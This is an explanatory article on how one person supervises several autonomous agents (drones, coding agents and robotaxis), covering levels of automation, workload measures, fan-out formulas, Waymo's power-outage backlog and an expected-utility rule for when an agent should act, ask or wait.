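# Mixed-initiative and adaptive supervision of multiple agents under cognitive load

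## Supervising several agents at once

A person supervises several agents at once by giving them goals, watching their progress, and stepping in when something goes wrong. An agent is a robot, vehicle or computer program that pursues an assigned goal and can choose some of its own actions. The supervisor is called an "operator" in much of the literature. Engineers were studying supervisory work in the 1970s with remote-controlled undersea arms. Military researchers later studied it for drones, and software developers now supervise coding agents built on language models.

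*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A developer opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent: one to build a user interface feature, one to fix a server-side bug, and one to write tests. The bug-fixing session stops to ask for clarification while the others continue, and the developer answers. Then the interface session finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks for a dark theme. Of the 14 experienced developers Long and colleagues interviewed, eight usually ran three sessions at once, and all 14 complained of the effort of coordinating and monitoring their sessions. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which leave an agent stuck until someone looks.

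Suppose one person at a control station supervises four drones searching a flooded valley for survivors. Each drone flies its own route, avoids obstacles and sends back a picture when its software detects what may be a person. The supervisor divides up the valley, checks the pictures, decides where the rescue boat goes and redirects drones when the weather turns. Draper and van Breda describe the military version in their introduction to the work of a NATO task group, which ran 15 technology demonstrations across eight countries. The vehicles they envisage can make some decisions without the operator and outside the original mission plan. The operator has to judge quickly whether each decision was sensible and how it affects the rest of the mission.

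Supervising coding agents is much like supervising drones over a flood, except that a delay matters more with drones. Both lose time while they wait for an answer, but a drone also drains its battery.

### Supervisory control

The general name for this work is supervisory control, a concept that Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, did much to develop. A machine under supervisory control has sensors, motors and a computer, and can make its own decisions for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over directly, whereas in plain remote control the person controls every movement.

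With an undersea-arm controller built at MIT in the late 1970s, the operator decided what to do and the machine handled the repetition. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator pressed buttons to compose a short program: grasp the nut, turn it half a circle, pull gently. If the arm met resistance above a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the program started again. If not, the nut was free and control returned to the operator. The operator could also take over with the control stick at any moment.

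Early writers, including the National Research Council in *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), worried that supervisory jobs would leave operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Supervising several agents can create the opposite problem. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues ran five or six sessions at a time and was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

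When one person supervises many agents, the scarce resource is the supervisor's attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the problem as deciding which agents deserve scrutiny, since one person cannot review every decision made by a fleet of agents working continuously. Long and colleagues cite a measurement showing that a coding agent produces 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with about 5.3 a second for an adult reader. Three agents writing without pause would therefore produce roughly 19 to 26 times what their supervisor can read.

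Besides reading, a person who approves an agent's actions has to assess each decision as an expert would, anticipate unintended results, follow a plan of many steps and remember what the agent has already done, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Few people do all this. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) skimmed, relying on the agent's plan to judge how it had worked and on passing tests to judge whether the code was correct. The paper defends these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given the reading speeds, but tests miss errors that nobody thought to test for.

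### Scales and stages of automation

How much should the machine do? Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, answered with a scale of ten levels, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
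5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting.
10. The computer decides and acts on everything and ignores the person.

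Level 5 corresponds to management by consent and level 6 to management by exception. When the supervisor is busy elsewhere, an agent takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

Two systems rated "level 5" on a single scale could leave the supervisor with quite different jobs, because a machine may do a great deal of one part of a job and nothing of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. In the flooded valley, the drones might do all the filming and sort most of the pictures, while the supervisor still chooses where to send the boat.

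Which stage of a task is automated matters in practice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested thirty people in simulation trials in which the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, performance improved most when it carried out actions, but people who had handed over that stage recovered worse after a failure. When the automation chose between options, workload fell and people understood the situation better, yet performance barely improved. Having person and machine generate the options jointly was worse than leaving the job to either alone. One laboratory task is too little evidence to set a design rule for drones or coding agents. But the study does show that workload, understanding and performance can change independently, and that people who perform well while the automation works may still recover poorly when it fails.

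Sheridan himself came to doubt that any such scheme could determine a design. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he argued that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience and trial and error. The levels and stages are still useful for describing what a system does, but much less so for deciding what it should do.

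### Workload and situation awareness

Workload, or cognitive load, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks take up. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, review findings that performance suffers when workload is too high or too low. An overloaded supervisor cannot attend to all the available information. With too little to do, a supervisor becomes less alert and drifts "out of the loop", becoming more an observer than a supervisor, and is then slow to correct a failure.

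More capable agents change the supervisor's work rather than simply removing it. According to Hussein and Abbass, a person in charge of a robot with little autonomy plans and executes small actions, while a person in charge of a highly autonomous one monitors it, makes decisions about the whole mission and has to combine large amounts of information. Interruptions and frequent task switching add to the load, particularly when the tasks look alike or draw on the same mental resources. Switching among three coding sessions in near-identical terminal windows seems likely to add a lot of load.

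The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Her model has three levels. In the drone case, a supervisor at the first level knows that the third drone has a fifth of its battery left. At the second, she understands that it cannot finish its strip of the valley. At the third, she foresees that a gap in the search will open in ten minutes, and she can reassign another drone before it does.

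Researchers often test situation awareness by freezing a simulation at random moments, asking the person about the state of the mission, and checking the answers. They cannot do this in a real search because the questions would interrupt the work and the right answers are not known beforehand.

Giving agents more autonomy reduces a busy supervisor's workload, but it also reduces her situation awareness because she has less contact with what they are doing. Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates, even though they knew less about the team's actions as autonomy rose. A supervisor's preference for a system is therefore poor evidence that she still understands it.

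### How researchers measure workload

The most common instrument is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version they also compare the six scales in pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so each scale receives a weight between 0 and 5, and the weights sum to 15. With *w* for a weight and *r* for a rating from 0 to 100, the overall score is

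workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many studies skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings.

Another method gives the person a small extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If responses to the tone become slower or less accurate, the main task has presumably left less spare capacity. Physiological measures use the brain's electrical activity (EEG), variation in the time between heartbeats, or pupil width. Because these can be recorded continuously, some adaptive systems use them to estimate a supervisor's state during the work.

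The measures can disagree even when none of them is faulty, because they pick up different things. A questionnaire at the end of an hour reduces the whole hour to one judgement, which two frantic minutes may dominate or barely affect. Listening for a tone interferes only slightly with watching a map, so a tone-detection task can understate a heavy visual load. The heart responds to fear and movement as well as to thinking. Two supervisors may perform identically, catching every alert, even though one is comfortable and the other is at her limit. A supervisor who has given up on half the drones might even report less effort than one who is still trying to keep up.

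A tool that makes each agent easier to supervise may not reduce a person's total burden, because people may respond by taking on more agents. In a trial of the dashboard that Long and colleagues built for parallel coding, developers ran 3.25 agents at peak, compared with 2.31 without it. They also reported that tracking took less effort with the dashboard.

### Who changes the level of autonomy

An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do without the supervisor. A fixed level will sometimes be wrong, so many systems let it change during the work. Hussein and Abbass, following earlier authors, sort these systems by who changes the level. Suppose two drones report possible survivors at the same moment and fog blocks a third drone's route.

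Under adjustable autonomy, only the supervisor changes an agent's level of autonomy. For example, when she sees her queue building up, she might let a drone in fog choose its own detour. She stays in charge, but has to make the change when she has the least attention to spare. Hussein and Abbass give this extra load as the standing criticism of adjustable autonomy.

With adaptive autonomy, the system changes an agent's level of autonomy by itself when a trigger occurs. The trigger is an event or measurement that the designers have chosen, such as two unanswered reports. The drone in the fog would then start choosing its own route, and the supervisor could go on looking at pictures. One drawback is that the system now controls how much authority it has. Another is that if the supervisor misses the notice, she may think the drone is still waiting for her.

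In a mixed-initiative system, the supervisor and the agents can each start an action, ask a question or change who does what. A drone might propose a detour and ask for approval, or the supervisor might take over its route before it proposes anything. Hussein and Abbass suggest letting the system change who does what when time is very short and leaving it to the supervisor otherwise. This is attractive, but someone has to define "very short", and the supervisor has to know which rule applies when.

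Authors use these terms inconsistently. Hussein and Abbass write "adaptable" for what others call adjustable, and they apply "mixed initiative" mainly to shared decisions about the level of autonomy. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz list both "adjustable autonomy" and "sliding autonomy" as names for any view of autonomy as a matter of degree, whoever adjusts it. From here on, the three terms mean what they mean in the flood example, with "mixed initiative" in the broad sense.

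The word "autonomy" itself covers two ideas, what an agent is able to do and what it may do. Goodrich and colleagues observe that Sheridan's levels take some ability for granted and specify the relationship, that is, who may start, stop or interrupt an action. For ability they offer a separate measure, which they call fulfilment:

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

Here BP is the set of all courses of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit, SP is the subset that reaches the goal, and the bars stand for the size of a set. A value of 1 means the robot never needs help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool scores 1, although it can do very little.

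The more agents a person supervises, the more likely it is that at least one will need help. If four drones each have a fulfilment of 0.9, the chance that at least one needs help is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, compared with 10% for a single drone. This assumes that all courses of events are equally likely and that the drones fail independently. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively, depends partly on how often the agents need help.

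An agent given more freedom than its ability warrants will make mistakes that nobody has arranged to catch, and one given less will waste the supervisor's time with needless questions.

### Two tests for a design

Any design for supervising several agents raises the questions of whether it lowers the supervisor's workload and whether the supervisor still controls the important actions, especially the critical ones. Critical actions are those whose harm would be serious and hard to undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of its customer records or sending the only rescue boat to the wrong end of a valley.

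In the trial by Long and colleagues, 16 developers each worked through two small software projects of six tasks, one with the dashboard and one without, with 20 minutes for each project. With the dashboard, they finished 0.445 tasks a minute, 63% more than the 0.272 they finished without it, and reported less tracking effort and less switching between contexts. But their sense of control and their sense of success in redirecting the agents did not improve significantly.

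The trial was also short, and all its participants came from one company. It left out code review and merging, the steps where an agent's change enters the shared code and a bad change can start to harm other people. The trial therefore offers decent evidence that a better display makes several agents easier to follow, but almost none about whether a supervisor would stop a harmful change. Ratings of control could not answer that question either, because a person can feel firmly in charge while approving a change she has not understood.

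## How many agents one person can supervise

The number of agents one person can supervise, called fan-out, depends mainly on how long each agent can work unattended and how long the supervisor needs to help it. Robotics researchers expressed this as a formula in the early 2000s. The formula is a good starting point because its flaws are easy to see, but it is not a sound basis for staffing a control room.

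### The basic formula

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor needs to bring it back to acceptable performance, which includes working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and telling the agent.

Suppose a drone over the flooded valley searches usefully for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the supervisor's time. One full cycle lasts 12 minutes, and with a single drone she is free for 9 of them. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, derive the formula by filling that free time with other vehicles. Nine minutes hold three interactions of 3 minutes each, so she can look after three more drones besides the first:

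fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 9 / 3 + 1 = 4

Four drones would keep her busy for the whole cycle (4 × 3 minutes), which is too much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep her busy 75% of the time and two drones 50%, so a cautious planner would give her two.

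If the operator takes on a fifth drone, a round of interactions lasts 15 minutes instead of 12. In each round, every drone searches for 9 minutes, gets help for 3 and waits for 3. Five drones that search for 9 minutes in every 15 do as much searching as four drones that search for 9 in every 12, so adding agents beyond the fan-out only lengthens the queue.

Experiments show plateaus of this kind. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood, who did much of the early work on fan-out, found a plateau at about eight simulated robots in a search task. They suspected that where it occurred depended heavily on the task.

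The ratio also explains why more capable agents may not raise fan-out. A coding agent that works twice as long before it stops, but returns twice as much code to review, doubles both NT and IT and leaves the ratio unchanged. This may have limited the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues, most of whom ran three sessions at once.

The formula covers only identical agents. For a mixed fleet, one can add up the share of the supervisor's time that each agent takes, IT / (IT + NT), and stop adding agents before the total reaches 1. Each drone in the example takes a quarter of her time. A rescue boat that needs 5 minutes of help after every 5 minutes alone takes half, so one boat and two drones would occupy her completely. Nehme and Cummings point out that switching between different tasks also takes time, because the supervisor has to recall a different picture of the situation.

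### Adding wait times

The derivation above assumes that the drones take turns perfectly. According to Nehme and Cummings, this requires that requests come one at a time and get an immediate answer, that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs her, and that she always attends to the right vehicle. None of these conditions holds for long in practice. For example, two drones will sooner or later report possible survivors in the same minute.

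Cummings and Mitchell therefore add wait time (WT), which they trace to three sources. A drone waits during an interaction, while the supervisor is attending to it but has not yet worked out a new route. It waits in a queue while she deals with another drone. And it waits because she has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs her. The first kind of waiting is already part of IT, so only the other two enter the formula separately:

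WT = total queue waits + total waits from lost situation awareness

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose each drone in the example typically spends half a minute in the queue and another minute unnoticed. These 1.5 minutes of waiting reduce the fan-out from 4 to 3, since 9 / (3 + 1.5) + 1 = 3. With 6 minutes of waiting, it falls to 2.

The formula counts each minute a drone waits as a minute of the supervisor's time. This is right when she is idle because she has missed the alert. It is much less clearly right when the drone is waiting in a queue, because she spends that minute helping another drone, and the formula already counts the time she spends helping drones. The result is probably better read as a penalty for slow service than as an exact account of her time. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

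The basic fan-out formula assumes the supervisor is available the moment an agent needs her. The extended formula allows for waiting and reduces the fan-out accordingly. Neither is much use for agents that cannot wait. If four drones each need attention a quarter of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. This is tolerable if the drones can hover while they wait. If each would crash without an immediate answer, one person could safely supervise only one drone.

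Companies that run driverless vehicles try to build them so that they can wait safely for remote help. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its trucks must remain safe even when no remote assistant responds. A truck that gets no response would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, likewise says that its cars do not rely on remote assistants to avoid collisions. But Cummings and Mitchell warn that a mission can suffer badly when waits grow unexpectedly, even if every vehicle has a contingency plan.

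### How much capacity waiting removes

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets within set times. Nine of the participants were officers in training or on active duty, and none had flown drones operationally. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The supervisor watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander.

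Each person used one of four versions of the planning software. The "manual" version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the "passive" version turned it into a coloured timeline. The "active" version also highlighted periods when several drones would need the supervisor at once, and recommended changes. The "superactive" version used management by exception, arming and firing the weapons itself unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for replanning and one with 13.

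Most of the waiting occurred because supervisors didn't notice that a drone needed attention. Waits from this loss of situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction waits and 35 for queue waits. They made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, a supervisor forgot to arm and fire, leaving a drone circling, or failed to redirect one flying into a danger area.

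Including wait times reduced the predicted fan-out for the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction, 36%, came with management by exception. Software that fired the weapons by itself removed a good deal of work, but someone still had to notice when a plan no longer fitted the situation.

In the harder session, people with the active version had longer queues than those with the plain timeline or with management by exception. They became absorbed in fixing the bottlenecks that the software predicted and lost track of the drones that needed immediate attention. Following a recommendation sometimes removed one conflict but created another for them to fix.

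These percentages are weaker evidence than their frequent repetition might suggest. Only three people used each version of the software, and every participant supervised exactly four drones. The drop is therefore in the capacity that the formula predicts, and the experiment could not show whether performance would have collapsed at the predicted number. The finding that people often fail to notice a waiting drone deserves more confidence because it rests on direct measurement.

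### Neglect time depends on the supervisor too

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people supervised two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, the supervisor had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a robot's video. The maze "blew up" at the end of each session, destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

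People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but not when it grew to eight. They also lost more robots with teams of six or eight, so the best team size was between four and six. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze.

The researchers then checked whether the formulas could have predicted this result from measurements at a single team size. The basic formula could not, because its estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots in the measured session. It reached the right range only with measurements from six or eight robots.

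The reason was that neglect time increased with team size. People supervising two robots had time to reroute a robot whenever its movements looked erratic, while those supervising eight mostly left each robot alone until it reached its goal. The goals were also farther away for large teams, which lengthened neglect time further. Interaction time differed by little more than two seconds between the smallest and largest teams.

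The formula that includes wait times gave steadier predictions, but they were too low, possibly in part because it counts queueing twice. The more robots people supervised, the less often they attended to the one that most needed them.

A measured neglect time depends on both the robot's ability and the supervisor's habits. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by distinguishing how long a robot can operate by itself from how long the person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between ability and estimate grows.

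The drone example shows why it matters to estimate correctly how long a drone can work alone. The drone can search alone for 9 minutes, so the supervisor can handle 4 drones according to the basic formula, which this example uses instead of the new model. If she trusts each drone for only 3 minutes, she keeps returning before it needs her and can handle only 3 / 3 + 1 = 2 drones. If she trusts each one for 15 minutes, the formula gives a number higher than 4, but each drone may sit idle for 6 minutes before she returns.

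In the study by Perkins and colleagues, the two most common earlier models both overestimated fan-out, and the new one came closer. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a different task, with uncertainty from the environment, the robots and the interaction. Its model also keeps fan-out bounded once the researchers correct for measurement error, whereas a plain ratio approaches infinity as the measured interaction time approaches zero.

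Crandall and Cummings, however, got estimates that were too low from their smaller teams, even with the basic formula. Whether a formula overestimates or underestimates seems to depend on the task and on how the experimenter measures its terms. After three experiments, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes that fan-out depends on how well the supervisor's attention matches what the robots can do, not just on how autonomous they are. If that is right, a display that shows how long each drone can safely continue could raise fan-out without any change to the drones.

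### Swarms of a hundred robots

The formula seems to rule out one person supervising a hundred robots. If each interaction takes 3 minutes, a fan-out of 100 requires a neglect time of 297 minutes, almost five hours. Even then, one of the robots would need help every 3 minutes on average, so the supervisor would have no time for anything else.

Yet *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, an online study of large swarms, reports no plateau for some tasks. Its robots had no autonomy, so each robot's neglect time was close to zero and the formula would give a fan-out of about one. The two results are compatible if one command can go to many robots at once, because the formula estimates how many separate streams of decisions a person can handle, and a group that moves on one command needs only one stream.

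A supervisor can give such commands to a swarm in several ways. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes how a person can steer a leader robot that influences the others, or manage the whole group's pattern of behaviour. Suppose the supervisor in the valley divides 100 drones into five groups of 20. If each group can search for 12 minutes before it needs 3 minutes of her attention, her fan-out is five groups, so she can supervise all 100 drones.

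Perkins finds that supervisors need to control robots in groups at large scale, but that they then see less of each robot and have less power to direct it. Suppose one drone in a group of 20 has mud on its camera. The group finishes its strip and reports it searched, and the supervisor has no particular reason to doubt this, though nobody has looked at the muddy drone's share. If she does spot the problem, she has to find the drone, take it out of the group and redirect it separately. While she does this she is supervising one robot at a time, and with 100 drones she will have to do it often.

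One person can therefore supervise 100 robots if the task lets her treat them as a few groups and overlook some individual failures. She can't make a separate, considered decision for each of 100 robots, such as where to send a rescue boat. Claims about swarm size should state which kind of supervision was involved. Experimental evidence was also limited for a long time. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* mentions three earlier studies of swarm control, which had 5, 18 and 32 participants.

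### Driverless cars that all ask at once

Robotaxis appear to have the highest ratio of agents to supervisors in everyday use. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

Waymo has 3,000 cars and 70 remote assistants, or about 43 cars per assistant, but no assistant supervises 43 cars. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo explains that assistants do not monitor vehicles continuously. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool of assistants. An available assistant with the right certification answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to the pool. The ratio is also rough because the 70 include a specialist team that handles collisions and deals with the police, and the 3,000 presumably include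 cars that are parked or charging.

Distance might be a better measure of load. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. But we can infer little about fan-out from this figure without knowing how often the cars need help. Waymo withheld its request rates and operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential business information, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies, so the rate at which assistants give advice would be more informative than the number of requests.

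A shared pool of supervisors works well as long as cars need help at unrelated times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo cars to need help at the same time. The cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

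Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's own explanation. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and the delayed replies made the existing congestion worse. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area and told its cars to pull over.

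A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 70 assistants each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 210 a minute. On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars that each ask once an hour send about 50 requests a minute, which keeps the assistants busy a quarter of the time. Now suppose 600 cars in a blacked-out district each reach a dark junction after every minute of driving and ask for confirmation. Even if no other car asks for anything, the assistants cannot keep up, and each car waits about a minute and a half at every junction.

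In the basic formula, neglect time for those cars has dropped from an hour to a minute. Their fan-out has therefore dropped from 3,600 / 20 + 1 = 181 cars per assistant to 60 / 20 + 1 = 4, even though the company has the same cars and staff as the day before.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stuck robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. This is hard for a system that treats every car as a separate case. The fan-out formulas have the same weakness because they assume that helping one agent doesn't affect the others.

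Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should lengthen neglect time, and it addresses the cause of the backlog better than hiring would. But it also removes some of the human confirmations at dark junctions, which Waymo had introduced out of caution during its early deployment and says had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. He has a point, because an earthquake could cut the power, block roads and disrupt the phone network at once, and a fix for dark signals would deal with only part of that.

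Crandall and Cummings point out that shorter interactions are not always better. According to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The formulas don't account for such mistakes, so a supervisor who approved every request in one second without reading it would have a fan-out of 541 with the drones from the first example.

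### Why no fixed ratio holds

Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 drones, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Nothing suggests that more research will narrow these ranges to one correct number. In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, the same people, using the same software to control four drones, had significantly longer queues and missed more when they faced 13 unexpected events instead of 7. The number of agents one person can supervise may therefore change within half an hour as unexpected events become more or less frequent.

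An average is especially misleading when agents share a weakness. Four drones from different makers, flying over different valleys, will mostly need help at different times, but four coding agents that run on the same model and depend on the same test server may all stop when that server fails. The number of agents matters less for staffing than how many could need a person at once and how long each can safely wait.

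It seems more sensible to adjust the number of agents continually to the load. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors in real time how busy its remote assistants are. If necessary, it brings in more assistants, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Withdrawing cars can't help much with a sudden rise in load, because those already in traffic still need answers in the meantime. Coding agents are easier to adjust, because a developer can usually pause them with no worse consequence than a late result.

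## When an agent should act, ask or wait

The fan-out formulas take the rate at which agents ask for help as given, but designers partly choose it. An agent that is unsure what its supervisor wants can act on its best guess, ask her, or leave things as they are. Suppose a drone over the flooded valley detects a faint heat source just outside the strip it is searching. It could fly over and look, ask the supervisor whether to go, or carry on with its strip. If it always asks in such cases, it will fill her queue with small questions, but if it never asks, it will sometimes abandon its strip for a heat source that turns out to be livestock.

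### Three senses of "initiative"

Researchers describe the choice to act, ask or wait as a choice about taking the initiative, but they use "initiative" in several senses. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, list three from earlier work on conversational software: steering the conversation, starting work on a task, and taking control of the conversation by introducing a new goal. A drone that asks whether to check a heat source steers the conversation without starting a task. A drone that flies there unannounced starts a task. A drone that proposes moving the whole search to the next village introduces a new goal for everyone.

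A design can allow one kind of initiative and forbid another. For example, a supervisor may welcome questions from drones but not want them to set goals.

Jiang and Arkin define initiative in a robot mission as control over any element of the mission, from moving a motor to choosing goals. They count an initiative as mixed only if the person and the robot may each seize it from the other. Many systems described as mixed-initiative do not meet this standard, because only the person can take over. Jiang and Arkin measure the degree of mixing by dividing a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and counting how many of the three both sides may seize. If the supervisor alone sets goals and makes plans, but either she or a drone can take over the flying, the count is one.

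The count measures how much the two sides share, not how well the arrangement works. Letting a drone overrule the supervisor on where to send the rescue boat would help its team reach the maximum score of three, even though few people would want a drone to have that authority in a rescue.

Jiang and Arkin also distinguish systems by how they decide when to step in. A reactive system responds to an event, as when a drone climbs because its sensor detects a power line. A deliberative system first weighs the likely benefits and drawbacks, which takes longer but suits questions that can't be answered with a sensor, such as whether the supervisor would care about the heat source. A hybrid system uses both methods.

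### The expected-utility rule

The best-known deliberative rule comes from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes LookOut, an assistant that Microsoft researchers built for the Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

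The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Let *p* be the probability that the supervisor wants the action. For each option,

expected utility = *p* × (value if she wants the action) + (1 − *p*) × (value if she does not).

The following values for the heat source are made up, on a scale from 0 to 1:

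| Option | Action wanted | Action unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9*p* |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Flying to the heat source is very useful if the supervisor would have wanted it, but nearly worthless otherwise, because it leaves a gap in the search. Carrying on is ideal if the heat source is a sheep and poor if it is a person. Asking leads to the right decision either way, but it always interrupts her.

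If the drone could not ask, it would compare only the first two rows. They are equal when 0.1 + 0.9*p* = 1 − 0.6*p*, so *p* = 0.6. Above that probability it should go, and below it should stay. In general,

threshold = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is what the team loses if the agent acts when it should have waited (here 1 − 0.1 = 0.9), and *b* is what it loses if the agent waits when it should have acted (1 − 0.4 = 0.6). The more harm a wrong action does, the surer the agent has to be.

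If the drone can also ask, there are two thresholds instead of one. Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.8, so *p* is about 0.33. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.1 + 0.9*p* = 0.8, so *p* is about 0.78. The drone should carry on if *p* is below 0.33, ask if it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and go if it is higher.

An agent can skip this calculation if users set the two thresholds directly, as LookOut also allowed. This is easier for users than assigning a numerical value to the annoyance of an unwanted calendar. An agent can also take a more limited action instead of the full one. When LookOut could not work out which day a message meant, it showed the whole week and left the rest to the user. A drone could similarly turn its camera towards the heat source without leaving its strip.

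### How a busy supervisor changes the answer

If the supervisor is also dealing with two other drones, an interruption is more disruptive, and the expected utility of asking is only 0.6. Acting and waiting both have an expected utility of 0.64 when *p* = 0.6, and at every other value of *p* one of them has a higher expected utility than that. Asking is therefore never the best choice, at any level of uncertainty.

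A drone that estimates a 0.65 probability that its supervisor wants it to go would ask her if she had time to spare. If the only difference is that she is busy, it goes without asking, even though there is a 35% chance that she doesn't want it to.

Asking fewer questions when the supervisor is busy is partly sensible, since there is little point in asking someone who can't attend. But she is also least likely to notice a drone's wrong guess at those times. She may also misread the silence, because a drone that acts without asking when she is free has estimated a high probability that she would agree, but may act on a lower one when she is busy. A display could help by marking the actions that the drone would have asked about if she had been free.

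Asking can become worthwhile again when the stakes are higher. Suppose the drone is deciding whether to call out the only rescue boat, and an unwanted call is worth −10 instead of 0.1. (The thresholds depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between values, so values can be negative.) The expected utility of acting is now −10 + 11*p*. Even if asking is worth only 0.6, the drone should ask whenever *p* is between about 0.67 and 0.96. But above 0.96 it would still call out the boat without asking, which is a reason to require approval for some actions regardless of the calculation.

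A heavy workload affects the threshold for acting as well as the burden of a question. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deeply absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold. If the user is rushed, a missed chance to help does more harm, which lowers it. In the example, if the agent can only act or wait, reducing the value of an unwanted action from 0.1 to 0 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.625. Reducing the value of waiting when the user wants action from 0.4 to 0.1 instead lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5. A supervisor can easily be absorbed and rushed at the same time, so a designer who feeds a single workload score into the rule has to decide which of these effects the score represents.

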